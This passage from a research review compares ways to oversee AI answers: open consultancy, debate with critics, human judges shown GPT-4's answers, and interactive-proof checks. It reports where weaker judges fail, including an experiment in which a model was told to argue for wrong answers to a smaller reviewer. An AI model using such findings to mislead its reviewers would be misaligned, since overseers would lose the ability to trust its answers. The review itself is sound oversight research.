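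However, no model in this comparison chose a side. The researchers had already run each consultancy twice, once for each answer. They asked the model each question directly, then selected the runs where the assigned answer matched its reply. They reused the debates in the same way, labelling the debater with the matching answer as the one that had chosen. Every argument came from a model told to defend a particular answer, so no model was explaining an answer it had just reached. The judges couldn't have taken the choice into account either, because the researchers made the selection afterwards.

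The selected runs do provide some evidence that a model's own mistakes are harder to catch. Judges did about as well in the open condition as in the assigned one when the consultant defended a correct answer, but worse when it defended a wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the model makes mistakes on harder questions, whereas random assignment spreads wrong answers across easy and hard ones. Freedom to choose can't explain the difference, because the arguments came from the same assigned runs. An experiment that assigns every answer may therefore overstate how well a judge would catch an AI's own mistakes.

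### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a format in which a model came up with its own solution to a programming or logic problem and then argued for it. In the debate version, another copy of the model acted as a critic and decided whether to agree. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution, then ruled on whether the solution was correct.

The researchers scored judges on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that always agrees scores poorly. The table shows how much the critic added.

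| Task | AI that answers | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. With a simpler prompt, the drop for the first pairing was smaller (7.3 points) but still clear.

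Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might give an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can run the program on that input. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less themselves once they had a critique. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

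Letting the two sides respond to each other made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a single independent critique might be enough, at least for problems like these. The experiment measures whether judges can recognize a correct solution, not whether the AI's argument describes how the AI found that solution.

### People who see the AI's answer first

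In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied open consultancy with human judges. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

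After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. But their final accuracy was 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Half of them also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its claims, and they scored 73%. The researchers offered some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but their confidence still rose.

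Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. People who found support for one of GPT-4's claims may have taken it as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but online sources may also mislead non-experts on some of the questions, whether or not they have seen an AI's answer. Ten people who did the research without any AI help scored 73% on average, though two of them did better than all 106 other participants. Ten people are too few to separate the effect of seeing the answer from the difficulty of the questions.

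In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 192 people discussed four questions each with a model that had answered three of the four correctly. Half of them first read an argument for each possible answer. After the discussion, this group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Their advantage was clearest on the questions the model had got wrong. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, the researchers found no matching loss when the model was right. However, they hadn't planned this analysis, and the test they had planned, of overall improvement, showed no significant benefit.

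Some earlier research was more encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model could outperform both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those conversations in the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*. On general-knowledge questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who didn't (5.6). They suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. That works only while people know things the model doesn't. They add that their own disappointing results apply to the simple methods they tested and are little evidence about AI oversight in general.

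### Accepting an answer only after it passes checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) describes a protocol in which a person reviews one AI's claim and accepts it only after it has passed enough checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says, so the person doesn't have to rely on how convincing the argument seems. It therefore makes no difference whether the AI reached the claim itself or was given it.

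Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large tables of numbers, A and B, to get a third, C. The reviewer can pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If the test fails, the review ends. The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1 and doubles it after each pass, because a wrong C passes at most half the time. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, the reviewer waits until the score reaches at least 1/0.05, or 20. This takes five passes, which bring the score to 32.

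The protocol allows for human error in checking. In one example, which uses assumed error rates rather than measurements of real reviewers, five small checks would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. If a person multiplied the tables directly, the limit for accepting a wrong product would rise to 6.2%, because one long calculation offers more chances to make a mistake.

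The method is less useful when a false claim is wrong in only one place. The protocol's main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organizer picks a requirement at random, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and compares the times. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each check has only a 1% chance of finding the error. The organizer would need 299 random checks to bring the risk of missing the error below 5%, and could finish sooner by checking all 100 requirements once. For many questions, such as whether a legal argument is sound, there may be no complete list of requirements.

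Simulations in the same work used a second AI as the reviewer, without the formal checks or the evidence score. The AI under review gave its own answer and defended it against challenges. The table shows how often the reviewer accepted that first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set covering many subjects.

| Questions | AI under review | Reviewer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
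|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted Sonnet's wrong answers slightly more often than its correct ones, so Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

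In two further tests, researchers gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet also knew that the reviewer was a smaller model. Both rates are lower than the 15% of Sonnet's own mistakes that Haiku accepted on the same question set. This agrees with Kenton and colleagues' finding that a model's own mistakes are harder to catch. But the 15% comes from only 7 of 47 wrong answers, so the difference may be partly chance.

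### Design choices

These results support recording the AI's answer before anyone suggests one or assigns it a side. Without that record, researchers can't tell whether a judge is catching the AI's own mistakes or only falsehoods it was told to defend. Kenton and colleagues used such answers to sort their runs, but nobody in these experiments tested whether showing the record to a judge would help. Recchia and colleagues' results suggest that judges who see the AI's answer first may look for evidence that supports it, so it may be better to withhold the answer until they have weighed the arguments. The record will also be misleading if the AI's first answer was dishonest.

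Judges should also know whether the AI chose its side, because the same argument can justify 57% confidence in one case and 87.5% in the other. The arithmetic is sound, but no one has tested whether real judges would use the information well. Kenton and colleagues' judges could not know which runs would later count as open, and Recchia and colleagues told all their participants the same thing about GPT-4. A judge whose ratings train the AI should ignore whether it chose its side, for the reason Roger gives, though this advice is also untested.

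More evidence supports hearing the case against the AI's chosen answer. Hearing it helped judges catch mistakes in Kenton and colleagues' debates, in three of Elasky and colleagues' five pairings, and in Recchia and colleagues' earlier experiment. It may also lead judges to reject some correct answers, so it makes most sense where accepting a wrong answer would do more harm than rejecting a right one. If a claim can be broken down into checks with known error rates, a reviewer can require the claim to pass them, but no one has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough.
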